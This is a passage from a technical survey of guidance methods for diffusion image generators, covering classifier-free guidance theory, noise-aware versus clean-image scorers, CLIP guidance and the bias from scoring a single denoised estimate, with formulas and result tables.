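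Du, Durkan and colleagues (2023), in *Reduce, Reuse, Recycle*, met the same problem when they combined several diffusion models to satisfy several requests at once. They concluded that the sampler, not the models, caused the failures. Their remedy uses Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of methods that draw from a distribution through many small random moves. Applying an external scorer to a denoised guess adds a further bias.

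The outcome also depends on the sampler. Bradley and Nakkiran (2024), in *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector*, show that the original sampler, which adds fresh noise, and DDIM, which does not, produce different distributions under the same guidance, and that neither produces the tilted one. They also show that, in the limit of infinitely small steps, guiding the noisy sampler is equivalent to alternating between a DDIM step toward the plain conditional distribution and a random correction that sharpens the sample toward a tilted distribution at the current noise level. They choose the exponent of that tilted distribution to make the equivalence hold.

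For samplers without fresh noise, Jiang and Ma (2026), in *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design*, derive a formula for the difference:

sampled density ∝ p(x | y)^γ · p(x)^(1 − γ) · exp(−½ γ(γ − 1) · D(x))

The first two factors are the tilted distribution. D(x) sums the squared distance between the conditional and unconditional scores along the path that ends at x, with each noise level weighted by how fast the noise changes there. The last factor therefore makes a sample less likely if the two scores differed greatly along its path. Its coefficient, ½γ(γ − 1), is 1 at γ = 2 and 45 at γ = 10. The formula is exact, but it is hard to evaluate for a real model because the paths also depend on γ.

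The correction has no effect when the two scores differ by the same amount everywhere. Suppose the images that fit the request follow a normal distribution with mean 1 and variance 1, and all images together follow one with mean 0 and variance 1. Guidance then samples the tilted distribution exactly, so the error comes from the target distribution and not from the sampler. The tilted distribution has mean γ and variance 1, so at γ = 10 the mean of the samples is nine standard deviations above the mean of the images that fit the request.

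In other cases guidance overshoots even the tilted distribution. Chidambaram and colleagues analyse two classes with normal distributions of variance 1, centred at −1 and +1. They guide toward +1 with exact scores and no fresh noise. Write a for √ᾱₜ, the fraction of the clean signal's amplitude that is present, which rises from 0 to 1 during sampling. Their equation of motion then simplifies to

dx/da = 1 + 2(γ − 1) · P(wrong class | x)

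At the start the sample is pure noise and carries no information about its class, so the probability is one half and x moves at speed γ. The speed drops only once the product a · x is around 1, and by then x has reached roughly √γ. It does not move back afterwards. With γ = 10, a sample that starts at zero ends near 3.5, whereas the tilted distribution peaks at about 1.65. Chidambaram and colleagues prove that at large weights nearly all samples end above √(γ − 1).

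### An exact result for several kinds of image

In that example the request picks out one cluster from the data. Pfrommer and colleagues argue that in real models, the conditional model captures many distinct kinds of image that fit "red fox", while the unconditional model captures the data only coarsely and produces much worse samples. They therefore model the conditional distribution as a mixture of several normal components, all equally far from a common centre, and the unconditional distribution as a single normal distribution at that centre, all with the same covariance Σ. This lets them write down the distribution that guidance samples from.

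Apart from a fixed drift toward the centre, only the conditional model moves the samples, and guidance multiplies this motion by γ. The faster motion is exactly right for sampling a larger mixture, whose components lie γ times as far from the centre and have γ times the variance. But sampling that mixture correctly would also require starting noise with γ times the variance. The actual sampler starts from ordinary noise, so it starts too rarely at outlying points and too often near zero. The result is the larger mixture reweighted by a factor that is highest at the sample generated from zero noise.

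Their one-dimensional case has components at −3 and 3 with variance 1, and an unconditional distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. At γ = 3, the larger mixture has its centres at −9 and 9, with variance 3. The reweighting factor is

√γ · exp(−½(γ − 1) · z²)

where z is the value of a standard normal variable that has the same percentile rank as x has in the larger mixture. At x = 7 the factor is 1.69 and at x = 11 it is 0.16. The larger mixture gives these two points the same density, but guidance makes the inner one ten times as likely. The table describes the right-hand component, with values calculated from the formulas.

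| Distribution | Median | Middle half of the samples |
|---|---|---|
| Plain conditional sampling, γ = 1 | 3.0 | 2.3 to 3.7 |
| Tilted distribution, γ = 3 | 9.0 | 8.3 to 9.7 |
| Larger mixture before reweighting, γ = 3 | 9.0 | 7.8 to 10.2 |
| What guidance samples, γ = 3 | 8.1 | 7.2 to 9.0 |

Here guidance falls short of the tilted distribution, whereas it overshot in the example with classes at −1 and +1. Almost all of the degradation comes from the tilted distribution itself. A sampler that reached it exactly would put the samples even further from the data.

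The pull toward the zero-noise sample has a limit. Pfrommer and colleagues prove that the reweighting factor falls off no faster than a normal curve with variance γ/(γ − 1), measured in units of Σ. That variance stays above 1 at every weight, so the reweighting never collapses the samples to a single point. Consistent with this, samples still varied at γ = 12 in their test on prompts with two plausible outcomes.

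Their other tests used Stable Diffusion 1.5, FLUX.2-klein-base-9B and models they trained themselves on ImageNet. They generated 10,000 images per prompt or class at each weight and clustered those from γ = 1. Higher weights moved each cluster along the line from the unconditional mean to the cluster's mean at γ = 12, and had no net effect along random directions. That finding is weaker than it looks, because they defined the line by where the cluster ended up and chose random directions perpendicular to it. Their test of the skew is more informative. They measured each cluster along the line from the overall mean for the prompt or class to the cluster's own mean, and rescaled the measurements to the same average and spread at every weight. At high weights the distributions leaned inward, as the formula predicts.

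They also started the sampler from noise with variance γ, which in theory should remove the inward pull. The images had strong artefacts because the network had not been trained on such noise, but they looked more varied in layout and style than the ordinary guided samples. Starting from zero noise produced flat or striped pictures on some models.

### Where the theories disagree

The equal covariances in this model are unrealistic, as Pfrommer and colleagues acknowledge, and they affect how widely samples spread within a cluster. In the table above, the middle half of the samples is wider under guidance than without it. Jin, Shi and Gu (2025), in *Stage-wise Dynamics of Classifier-Free Guidance in Diffusion Models*, also combine a mixture with a single broad unconditional distribution, but their components are narrower than the unconditional distribution. They find that guidance instead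 draws neighbouring samples within a cluster closer together late in sampling, so fine variation disappears. Narrow components probably describe images better, because photographs of one breed of dog in one pose differ far less than photographs in general.

Their analysis also explains why rarer kinds of image are lost. At high noise, guidance pulls every sample toward γ times the average of all the components, and common components dominate that average. As the noise falls, each sample settles into one component. In the two-component case, they prove that some region of starting points leads to the rarer component at any weight, but with strong guidance the early pull has already carried most samples out of that region. This suggests using different weights at different noise levels.

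Pavasovic and colleagues (2025) reach a more favourable conclusion in a high-dimensional analysis of two clusters, where the request selects one. As Pfrommer and colleagues and Jiang and Ma summarize the result, guidance overshoots the selected cluster's mean and shrinks its variance in finite dimensions, but both errors vanish as the number of dimensions grows.

The example with values of −1 and +1 suggests why. At the noise level ᾱₜ = 0.5, a noisy value at the centre of the "right" class had an 88 per cent probability of being "right", a log-odds of 2. If an image has 100 pixels, all equal to −1 or all equal to +1, each with its own noise, the log-odds at the centre become 200. The class is then beyond doubt, so guidance no longer has any effect and the remaining steps can bring the sample back to the data.

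Sweeps on real models show that strong guidance does harm samples, although this result alone would predict almost no harm for images, which have thousands of dimensions. The analysis's assumptions probably explain the difference. Jin, Shi and Gu point out that this analysis, like most others, treats the images that fit a request as a single cluster, so it cannot show the loss of rarer kinds. Two clusters that differ in every pixel are also unusually easy to tell apart. Two breeds of terrier differ in only a few features, and the breed in a noisy image can remain unclear until late in sampling. The analysis also assumes exact scores.

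### When the networks leave familiar ground

Chidambaram and colleagues also consider data with hard limits, such as pixel values. One class occupies an interval of positive numbers, and the other occupies its mirror image below zero. Every point in the positive interval belongs to the positive class, so tilting does not favor any of these points over the others. Guidance still moves samples toward the end of the interval farthest from the other class. At large weights nearly all samples land close to that end, and their distance from it shrinks in proportion to 1/√(log(γ − 1)). This happens with perfect scores, and the samples become extreme examples of the class while staying inside the interval.

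On the way there, the sample first overshoots the edge before returning. While outside, it is in a region that noisy training images rarely reach. The training loss is an average over such images, so a network can be badly wrong in that region while barely raising its loss. If the prediction there points the wrong way, the sample does not return.

Chidambaram and colleagues prove this by constructing, for any level of score error ε, a dataset and a pair of slightly wrong scores for which a large enough weight sends nearly every sample outside the support of the data. The required weight grows with √(log log(1/ε)), apart from constants and slowly varying factors. Cutting the error from one in a million to one in a trillion raises that expression by only 12 per cent. This is a worst case, and real networks may make less harmful errors, but it shows that a small training loss alone cannot guarantee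 that samples stay within the support at high weights.

They looked for the swing in three settings. With two square patches of uniform data, average paths overshot and returned at high weights, and the best results came at γ = 4, before the swing became pronounced. Small images of handwritten digits behaved the same way, and γ = 4 again looked best. On ImageNet, they guided Dhariwal and Nichol's unconditional model with its classifier, and the swing did not appear even at λ = 25. They suspect that ImageNet classes overlap too much for any single direction to show it. They also estimated the direction from only 50 images on each side.

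The ImageNet runs produced pixel values outside the legal range of 0 to 255 at high weights. Of the weights tried, λ = 5 was the largest that produced no such values, and the researchers thought its images looked best. They judged this by eye on a few classes and call it a minimal demonstration. Still, counting illegal values before the final clipping takes almost no computation and gives an early warning of one kind of damage, though an image can be bad with every pixel in range.

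Many current models run the sampler on a compressed representation of the image, called a latent, which a separate decoder network turns into pixels. Latents have no legal range, as pixel values do, but their size can serve as a similar check. In *Angle Domain Guidance*, Jin, Xiao and colleagues (2025) measured the norm of the latents (the square root of the sum of their squared values) in Stable Diffusion 3.5 on 100 prompts. The average norm rose with the guidance weight, and images with larger latents were more saturated. They also prove, for a mixture of normal distributions, that guidance toward a class on the outer surface of the data always moves a sample further out than plain conditional sampling from the same noise. The decoder then receives latents larger than was usual in its training data, which may explain part of the garish colour. The average norm at γ = 1 gives a baseline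 for detecting these oversized latents.

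## Choosing a scorer trained on noisy images or on clean ones

Most published image classifiers and the public CLIP models were trained only on clean images. During sampling, the image stays noisy until the last steps, so the inputs to these scorers differ from their training data. To guide sampling, one can train a scorer on noisy images, apply a clean-image scorer to the noisy sample anyway, or apply it to the denoised estimate.

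### The gradients and their costs

A noise-aware scorer receives the noisy sample and usually the step number too. Guidance uses its gradient with respect to the noisy sample:

∇ log p(y | xₜ, t)

Each sampling step needs one forward and one backward pass through the scorer, but most of the compute goes into training it. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2023) estimate in *Elucidating the Design Space of Classifier-Guided Diffusion Generation* that training an ImageNet classifier at 128 by 128 pixels takes more than 200 GPU-hours. New labels or a different noise process require further training.

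A noise-unaware scorer c, applied to the noisy sample, uses a similar expression without the step number:

∇ log c(y | xₜ)

The cost per step is about the same, and there is nothing to train.

If the same scorer rates the denoised estimate, the gradient must also pass back through the denoiser. By the chain rule,

∇ log c(y | x̂₀(xₜ)) = Jᵀ · g

where g is the gradient of log c with respect to the denoised estimate x̂₀, and J is the matrix of derivatives of x̂₀ with respect to xₜ. Again there is no scorer to train, but every step now includes a backward pass through the diffusion network, which greatly increases memory use and sampling time. Ma and colleagues avoid that pass by leaving out J and adding g directly to the sampler's mean.

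### Why a clean-image scorer fails on noisy samples

The problem appears in the earlier example, with clean values of −1 ("left") and +1 ("right"), if we add a second pixel that is zero in every clean image. Suppose a classifier computes the log-odds of "right" as 3 times the first pixel plus 50 times the second. The factor of 50 has no effect during training, so the classifier labels every clean image correctly.

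At the noise level ᾱₜ = 0.5, the noise in each pixel has a standard deviation of 0.71. In the second pixel, this noise typically shifts the log-odds by about 35 either way, while the signal in the first pixel contributes only about 2. Accuracy drops to 52 per cent, although a classifier that ignored the second pixel would reach 84 per cent. The classifier's gradient points almost entirely along the irrelevant second pixel, and it vanishes whenever the noise there is strongly positive, because the classifier then gives "right" a probability close to 1.

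A perfect denoiser sets the second pixel back to zero, which restores the accuracy to 84 per cent. It also corrects the direction of the gradient. Sastry, Dumpala and Oore (2023), in *DiffAug*, prove that for a perfect denoiser J is proportional to the covariance of the clean images that could have produced the noisy one. In the notation used here,

J = √ᾱₜ / (1 − ᾱₜ) · Cov(x₀ | xₜ)

Multiplying by J strengthens the gradient in directions along which plausible clean images differ and removes its components in other directions. When the first pixel is −0.5, the gradient g is about (2.6, 43), and multiplying by J gives (2.3, 0). If the sampler leaves out J, the second component stays at 43.

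The result of 2.3 is close to the exact gradient in the first pixel, 2.275, but this depends on the factor of 3. With a factor of 6, the classifier would make the same decisions about clean images, but the result would be 5.2. A separate error is that scoring a single denoised guess can overshoot even when the clean-image scorer is perfect.

*GradCheck* tested classifiers on synthetic images, each showing one of four kinds of sports ball on a white background. A classifier trained on clean images correctly identified 99.2 per cent of clean images but only 26.65 per cent of noisy ones, close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing. The same network trained on noisy images reached 64.1 per cent on noisy images and still exceeded 99 per cent on clean ones. The noisiest third of the images had no visible structure, so a classifier that guessed on those and was perfect on the rest would reach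 only about 75 per cent.

The researchers measured the cosine similarity between the guidance directions at successive steps to see whether the gradients were stable. The similarity is 1 for identical directions and close to 0 for random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions. During most of sampling, it stayed fairly high for the noise-aware classifier and near zero for the noise-unaware one. The noise-unaware classifier was therefore pushing each sample in a nearly random direction at every step.

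The samples guided by the noise-unaware classifier were correspondingly poor. It classified only 10 of its 64 images as the requested ball, compared with 62 of 64 for the noise-aware classifier, and FID was 127 instead of 27. The experiment rescaled every gradient to a fixed relative length, so a meaningless gradient moved the sample as far as a useful one, which may have made the difference larger.

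The failure begins at low noise levels. *Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-robust Classifiers* tested a classifier trained on clean images on whether celebrity photographs showed women. Its accuracy fell to chance within the first quarter of the 400 noising steps and stayed there. According to the noise schedule, an image at the end of that quarter still has about 88 per cent of its original amplitude, and a person could probably still recognise the face.

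### CLIP guidance and GLIDE

In 2021 many people making AI-generated art online used a program by Katherine Crowson that steered a diffusion model with a public CLIP model that had not been trained on noisy images. Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues (2021) note in *GLIDE*, an OpenAI paper on text-to-image generation, that this approach typically needed augmentations and auxiliary losses to produce recognisable images. With augmentations, CLIP scores randomly altered copies of the image, so a pattern that raises the score at only one position or size has less effect. Auxiliary losses are extra penalties, such as one on abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels, which discourages grain, or one on pixel values outside the legal range, which discourages blown-out contrast.

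Nichol and colleagues suspected that such additions were needed because CLIP had not been trained on noisy or blurry images. They therefore trained a "noised CLIP" with the original objective, but gave its image encoder the noisy image and the step number. The rating is the dot product of the image and text encodings, and the guided step uses its gradient in place of the classifier's.

To compare the two approaches, they used a noised CLIP to guide Dhariwal and Nichol's ImageNet model at 64 by 64 pixels, with λ = 15 and no augmentations or auxiliary losses. That model expects a class label, so they gave it a random one at each step. They then enlarged the images to 256 pixels with a separate diffusion model and judged them equal to or better than those from Crowson's program. This supports training the scorer on noisy images, but they compared the results by eye, and some of the difference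 may come from the models, since Crowson's program guided a different one that generated 256-pixel images directly.

They also compared noised CLIP guidance with classifier-free guidance on their own text-to-image model, raising the weight of each. Classifier-free guidance gave nearly the best available trade-offs between FID and Inception Score and between precision and recall. But CLIP guidance raised the CLIP score, which measures how well an image matches its caption, much further than classifier-free guidance did at the same FID.

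Nichol and colleagues suspected that CLIP guidance was producing adversarial patterns for the CLIP model used for evaluation, so they had people compare pairs of images instead. Evaluators chose the more photorealistic image or the one that better matched the caption, with 1,000 comparisons for each question. Each method ran at the weight people had preferred in an earlier sweep, λ = 2 for CLIP guidance and γ = 3 for classifier-free guidance. They published the results as Elo ratings, which the table converts to expected win rates, counting a tie as half a win.

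| Comparison | Photorealism | Match to caption |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP guidance against no guidance | 52% | 69% |
| Classifier-free guidance against CLIP guidance | 71% | 62% |

CLIP guidance helped images match their captions but barely improved realism, and people preferred classifier-free guidance for both realism and caption match, which disagreed with the CLIP score. This fits the suspicion of adversarial patterns, but the same result could occur if the CLIP score gives too much weight to some visible features.

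The CLIP model used for evaluation was a different network from the noised CLIP that guided the sampler, but the two were too closely related for it to be a good held-out scorer. Half of the noised CLIP's training mixture was the original CLIP's training data. The result also shows that a scorer trained to handle noisy images can still overrate some images, and the same applies to noise-aware scorers trained on human preferences.

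### Scoring the denoised estimate

Applying a clean-image scorer to the denoised estimate removes most of the noise from its input, but the estimate is blurry at high noise levels and changes during sampling. *GradCheck* tested whether this approach was good enough, both alone and with ADAM, a method from neural network training that smooths gradients. ADAM keeps a running average of the gradient and divides it by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient.

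| Scorer | Input | ADAM | Classified as requested | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise-aware | Noisy sample | No | 96.9% | 26.6 |
| Noise-aware | Denoised estimate | No | 81.3% | 38.1 |
| Noise-aware | Denoised estimate | Yes | 78.1% | 34.5 |
| Noise-unaware | Noisy sample | No | 15.6% | 126.5 |
| Noise-unaware | Noisy sample | Yes | 15.6% | 127.5 |
| Noise-unaware | Denoised estimate | No | 39.1% | 103.3 |
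| Noise-unaware | Denoised estimate | Yes | 85.9% | 24.3 |

Smoothing did not help the noise-unaware classifier on noisy samples, because averaging nearly random gradients does not make them informative. Using the denoised estimate helped this classifier somewhat, and combining it with smoothing helped much more. For the noise-aware classifier, which was trained on noisy images, switching to the denoised estimate made the samples worse.

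Each row is based on only 64 images, so the large differences are credible, but the small FID difference between 24.3 and 26.6 is not.

The same research group repeated the work in 2025 with 50,176 images per setting on two datasets. On the celebrity faces, the classifier's accuracy on denoised estimates stayed high across noise levels, but its gradient still changed more from step to step than the noise-aware classifier's. ADAM did less well than in the earlier work, with FID rising faster with the guidance weight than under noise-aware guidance and gradients becoming less stable at high noise.

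A simple moving average worked better:

smoothed gradient = 0.99 · previous smoothed gradient + 0.01 · new gradient

The average starts at zero, and the researchers deliberately left out the usual correction. If the gradient were constant, the smoothed gradient would reach 63 per cent of its full size after 100 of the 400 steps. The sampler therefore gives little weight to the earliest gradients, when the denoised estimate is least reliable. On the faces, this set-up reached an FID of 13.9 against photographs of the requested class, better than the noise-aware classifier achieved at any weight tested.

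FID against the requested class began to worsen above λ = 40 for the noise-aware classifier, whereas the smoothed noise-unaware classifier gave its reported result at λ = 150. Weights therefore do not carry over from one kind of scorer to another, so changing the scorer requires a new sweep of λ.

The researchers also applied the method to an existing diffusion model for larger face images. The guiding classifier classified more than 99 per cent of 1,024 samples as female, yet the faces that would have been male without guidance had changed only slightly. The changes may therefore be partly adversarial, which could be tested with a held-out classifier.

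Bansal and colleagues proposed Universal Guidance in 2023 as a general way to steer sampling with models pretrained on clean images. It scores the denoised estimate and can repeat the guided step several times at each noise level, adding noise back in between. Ma and colleagues point out that the original paper showed example images but no quantitative evaluation. They tested the repetition with an ordinary ImageNet classifier. One, two and three passes per step gave FIDs of 7.17, 7.06 and 7.14, while sampling time for 10,000 images rose from 14.1 to 18.0 GPU-hours. Repetition improved FID only slightly in this test, which covered just one part of Universal Guidance.

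According to *General and Efficient Steering of Diffusion Models*, methods of this kind often have weak or misaligned gradients, especially at high noise. A misaligned gradient raises the rating without moving the sample toward real images of the requested kind. Shen and colleagues analysed such gradients in *Understanding and Improving Training-free Loss-based Diffusion Guidance* (2024).

A classifier can also use both the noisy sample and the denoised estimate, and Sastry and colleagues trained one that does. On ImageNet photographs with random amounts of noise, its accuracy was 36.1 per cent, compared with 33.8 for a classifier given only the noisy version, and FID improved from 5.44 to 5.24. On CIFAR-10, blanking out the noisy input lowered its accuracy from 57.2 to 50.1 per cent, while blanking out the denoised input reduced it to chance, so the classifier was relying mainly on the denoised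 estimate. This design needs both training on noisy images and a backward pass through the diffusion network.

Adversarial training teaches a classifier to resist adversarial patterns and also makes its gradients look more like parts of an image. However, *Enhancing Diffusion Model Guidance through Calibration and Regularization* (Javid, Bagheri and González-Prelcic, 2025) describes the gain over Dhariwal and Nichol's classifier guidance as minor.

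### When clean-image classifiers compete

The results so far favour noise-aware scorers unless the denoised estimate is combined with careful smoothing. Ma and colleagues judged clean-image classifiers more favourably. They used ResNet classifiers straight from a public library and argued that good guidance depends on calibration as well as accuracy.

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. To measure this, one sorts its predictions into groups by confidence and compares each group's average confidence with the share of correct predictions. If the average confidence in one group is 90 per cent but only 60 per cent of the predictions are right, the gap is 0.3. The expected calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by group size.

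Ma and colleagues measured this error along 250 sampling steps on ImageNet at 128 pixels. In the last 50 steps, where little noise remains, Dhariwal and Nichol's noise-aware classifier was better calibrated. At higher noise levels the ResNet was better. The order of FID matched:

| Classifier | Average calibration error | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Noise-aware | 0.51 | 8.27 |
| ResNet | 0.35 | 7.17 |
| ResNet, then noise-aware for the last 50 steps | 0.28 | 6.94 |

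They support the link with a proof that, under certain smoothness conditions, accurate class probabilities imply accurate gradients. A classifier vulnerable to adversarial patterns can violate those conditions, because its output can change sharply over tiny distances. Calibration also doesn't guarantee accurate probabilities for individual images. A classifier that gives each of 1,000 equally common classes a probability of 0.001 for every image is perfectly calibrated, but its gradient is zero, so it cannot guide sampling. The measurements are not very precise either. The paper reports errors of 0.35, 0.28 and 0.34 in different comparisons for what appears to be the same ResNet set-up, with an FID of 7.17.

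The practical changes have firmer support. Each row in the next table comes from a separate comparison on 10,000 images.

| Change to the ResNet guidance | FID before | FID after |
|---|---|---|
| Rate the denoised estimate instead of the noisy sample | 8.61 | 7.17 |
| Replace the network's sharp-cornered activation function with a smooth one | 7.17 | 6.61 |
| Reduce the pull of the normalizing term | 6.20 | 5.27 |
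| Guide more strongly at middle noise levels | 5.57 | 5.24 |

The change to the normalizing term keeps guidance from fading late in sampling. A classifier computes a number fᵢ, called a logit, for each class i, and the log-probability of class y is f_y − log Σ exp(fᵢ). Its gradient is

∇f_y − Σ pᵢ∇fᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability of class i. When the classifier becomes certain of y, the sum approaches ∇f_y and the two parts cancel. Guidance then fades, even if the image is unfinished. Ma and colleagues halve the logits inside the normalizing term, which makes the rating f_y − log Σ exp(0.5 fᵢ). When f_y dominates, this is about 0.5 f_y, so half of the gradient survives however certain the classifier is.

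Unlike a log-probability, the new rating has no upper limit of zero, so the change removes a safeguard against high weights. The change improved FID at the weights Ma and colleagues chose, but those results do not show that higher weights are safe.

With all the changes, FID on 50,000 images was 2.36 with a 50-layer ResNet and 2.19 with a 101-layer one. Published figures were 5.91 without guidance, 2.97 with the noise-aware classifier and 2.43 with classifier-free guidance. The ResNet also lowered the FID of a diffusion model that already used classifier-free guidance from 2.27 to 2.12, with slightly lower precision and slightly higher recall. But the network used to compute FID was trained on the same ImageNet labels as the ResNets, so a shared weakness could account for part of these gains.

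Javid and colleagues addressed the vanishing gradient. In their tests, the most confident quarter of samples had class probabilities near 1 throughout most of sampling. They added a term to the guidance that pulls the classifier's prediction toward a nearly even spread over the 1,000 classes, with about 10 per cent on the requested one. When the classifier exceeds that percentage, the term pushes the requested class's logit back down to counteract overconfidence. The gains were small. The 101-layer ResNet's FID improved from 2.19 to 2.14, a related version reached 2.13, and recall rose by 0.01 to 0.02.

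They also fine-tuned a noise-aware classifier with a loss intended to improve calibration, which lowered FID from 6.15 to 5.94 on 10,000 images. The loss compares each prediction's confidence with 1 if the prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the classifier is right on 70 per cent of a set of images, the average loss with little smoothing is lowest when its confidence is 1, not 0.7. The improvement may therefore have a cause other than better calibration.

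The baseline that Javid and colleagues report also weakens the case for the ResNet. For 10,000 images guided by a noise-aware classifier, they report an FID of 6.15, whereas Ma and colleagues report 8.27. Javid and colleagues measured 5.34 for the fully tuned 50-layer ResNet, which is still better, but by 0.81 against their own baseline rather than 2.93 against Ma and colleagues'.

### Steering without a scorer's gradient

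*General and Efficient Steering of Diffusion Models* (2026) uses labelled examples instead of a scorer. At high noise, it adds the difference between the outputs of two simple statistical denoisers to the denoised estimate. One denoiser is fitted to examples of the requested class and the other to all the data. At lower noise, it adds a fixed direction to the diffusion network's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes. A separate algorithm learns this direction beforehand by finding what distinguishes the requested class from the rest.

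The CIFAR-10 results cover all the main approaches. The diffusion model was unconditional, a separate classifier evaluated the samples, and the times are for 16 images.

| Method | Judged as requested | FID | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Guidance | 45.9% | 94 | not given |
| TFG, the strongest method using clean-image classifiers | 77.1% | 73.9 | 101.7 s |
| Noise-aware classifier | 86.0% | 41.9 | 6.9 s |
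| Steering from examples | 96.6% | 41.4 | 6.2 s |

On four ImageNet classes, steering from examples reached 75.8 per cent accuracy, compared with 59.8 per cent for TFG, and took 7.9 seconds per image instead of 79.7. Preparation took about 25 minutes, so the faster sampling makes up for it after about 22 images. The method needs examples of whatever the user requests, and it remains weak on fine distinctions. For four bird species, three of them absent from the diffusion model's training classes, its accuracy was 14.1 per cent, still higher than TFG's 2.2 per cent.

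The noise-aware classifier clearly beat the clean-image methods in this comparison, but the tuned ResNet came out ahead in Ma and colleagues' tests. This is probably because they guided a diffusion model that already received the class label. That model supplied the class at high noise, so the ResNet only had to sharpen the result. With an unconditional model, the scorer must supply the class from the start, when the denoised estimate is very blurry. A clean-image classifier applied to the denoised estimate is therefore a reasonable choice for a model already conditioned on the request, but a noise-aware scorer or steering from examples is safer for an unconditional model.

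### Testing a scorer before using it

A short test can rule out an unsuitable scorer before a full sweep of weights.

1. Take a few hundred labelled images, add noise at about ten levels from low to high, and record the scorer's accuracy on the noisy images and on their denoised estimates. If accuracy on noisy images falls to guessing while the objects are still visible, do not apply the scorer to the noisy sample.

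2. Run the guided sampler on a few dozen seeds at a low weight and record the cosine similarity between successive gradients. Values near zero for most of the run indicate nearly random directions. High accuracy is not enough to skip this check, because the face classifier was accurate on denoised estimates while its gradients were still unstable.

3. If the gradients are unstable on the denoised estimate, try a moving average and repeat the measurement. Averaging raises the similarity even when the gradients carry no information, as ADAM did for *GradCheck*'s noise-unaware classifier on noisy samples, so also confirm with a held-out scorer that more samples show the requested class.

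## The error from scoring a single denoised guess

Even a scorer that never misjudges a clean image can push a sample too far if it rates only one guess at the finished image. Exact guidance instead needs the average over all the clean samples that xₜ could become, and follows the gradient of its logarithm:

exact push = ∇ log (average of exp(λ r(x₀)) given xₜ)

If a single guess x̂ replaces the average, the logarithm and the exponential cancel:

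one-guess push = λ ∇ r(x̂)

A sampler computes this second expression whenever it applies a clean-image scorer to the denoised estimate.

Averaging over a few guesses may not be much better. Suppose λr is 12 for one in 10,000 of the possible clean samples and zero for the rest. The true average of exp(λr) is 17.3, nearly all of it from the rare samples. Eight random guesses miss them 99.9 per cent of the time and average 1. When the eight include one, the average is over 20,000. *How to Guide Your Flow* (2026) explains that such estimates approach the right gradient as the number of guesses grows, but are biased at any finite number and can vary widely because highly rated samples are rare.

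### A case with exact formulas

Dandapanthula and Boffi calculated the resulting error for a normal prior and a rating of −(x − a)², which is highest at the target a. Take a prior with mean 0 and variance 1. Given a noisy sample, the possible clean values then follow a normal distribution centred on the denoised estimate x̂₀. Call its variance s². This is the remaining uncertainty about the clean sample, and for this prior it equals the noise variance, 1 − ᾱₜ. The two pushes are

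exact push = −2λ(x̂₀ − a) · J / (1 + 2λs²)

one-guess push = −2λ(x̂₀ − a) · J

where J is the derivative of x̂₀ with respect to xₜ. Their guess is a random draw from the possible clean values, but in this case its average push is the same as that from scoring the denoised estimate.

Scoring a single guess therefore produces a push 1 + 2λs² times as strong as the exact one. At λ = 4, this factor is 9 at pure noise, 5 at ᾱₜ = 0.5 and 1 at the end of sampling. The exact push is weaker when the clean value is uncertain because a wide spread of possible values already includes some near a. Those values dominate the average of the exponentials, so moving x̂₀ closer to a raises the average only a little.

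The finished samples follow a normal distribution under either push:

| | Mean, as a fraction of the way to a | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Exact tilt | 2λ / (1 + 2λ) | 1 / (1 + 2λ) |
| One guess | 2√λ · e^(−λ) · ∫₀^√λ e^(u²) du | e^(−2λ) |

The next table gives values for a prior variance of 1. For any other prior variance σ², λσ² replaces λ and the variance is multiplied by σ².

| λ | Mean, exact | Mean, one guess | Variance, exact | Variance, one guess |
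|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 1.08 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 1.21 | 0.111 | 0.0003 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 1.06 | 0.048 | 0.000000002 |

At λ = 4, scoring one guess moves the mean past the target and leaves almost no variety in the samples. The average rating may not show this. When a = 2, the average rating is nearly the same for the exact tilt (−0.16) and one guess (−0.17), but the standard deviation of the samples is 0.33 for the exact tilt and 0.02 for one guess.

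The overshoot happens early. With c for √ᾱₜ, which rises from 0 to 1 during sampling, the one-guess equation of motion simplifies to

dx/dc = 2λ(a − c · x)

Here c · x is the denoised estimate. At first c is close to zero, so the estimate stays far from a even if x moves quickly. At λ = 4, the mean of the samples rises to 2.16a at c = 0.46, then falls back to 1.21a. The exact push would have brought the mean to only 0.41a at c = 0.46. With a = 2, the peak is more than four standard deviations from the mean of ordinary noisy samples, where a real network's predictions may be poor. The formulas assume perfect predictions, so they leave out any damage from poor ones.

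### More guesses and better guesses

Adding guesses corrects the push slowly. Dandapanthula and Boffi prove that, for a normal prior and this rating, using k guesses per step instead of one moves the finished samples by at most a constant times √(log k). Raising k from 8 to 1,000 multiplies that limit by only 1.8. The farthest of k random draws from a normal distribution is typically about √(2 log k) standard deviations from the mean, so if the target is well beyond the plausible clean values, none of the guesses will be near it.

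The denoised estimate is blurry at high noise, so another approach is to improve the guess. In *End-to-End Diffusion Latent Optimization Improves Classifier Guidance*, Wallace, Gokul and colleagues (2023) rated the finished image instead and followed the gradient back through all 50 sampling steps to adjust the starting noise. Storing every intermediate result would have taken nearly a terabyte of memory, so they used a sampler that can run exactly in reverse and recomputed those results as needed.

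They guided Stable Diffusion toward particular kinds of bird, dog and aircraft. Compared with no guidance, their method, which uses a more accurate guess, improved FID by 3.2, 5.3 and 0.4 per cent respectively, whereas scoring the one-step estimate worsened it by 6.1, 0.3 and 13.7 per cent.

*How to Guide Your Flow* scores the endpoint that the unguided sampler would reach from the current sample without fresh noise, which is still only one guess. Dandapanthula and Boffi show that with their normal prior, scoring this endpoint never moves the mean past a but removes too much variety. When the mean has moved 0.89 of the way, the variance is 0.012, about a ninth of what the exact tilt leaves.

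### Damping the weight

Because one guess pushes too hard by a known factor in the normal case, the sampler can divide the weight by that factor:

damped λ = λ / (1 + 2λs²)

With a prior variance of 1 and λ = 4, s² is 1 at pure noise and the damped weight is 4/9, or about 0.44. The weight rises to 0.8 at ᾱₜ = 0.5 and reaches the full 4 at the end, when no uncertainty remains. Damping the weight this way recovers the exact tilt with a single guess and no extra computation.

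A smaller constant weight cannot do the same, as these values from the one-guess formulas show:

| Weight used with one guess | Mean, as a fraction of the way to a | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Constant 4 | 1.21 | 0.0003 |
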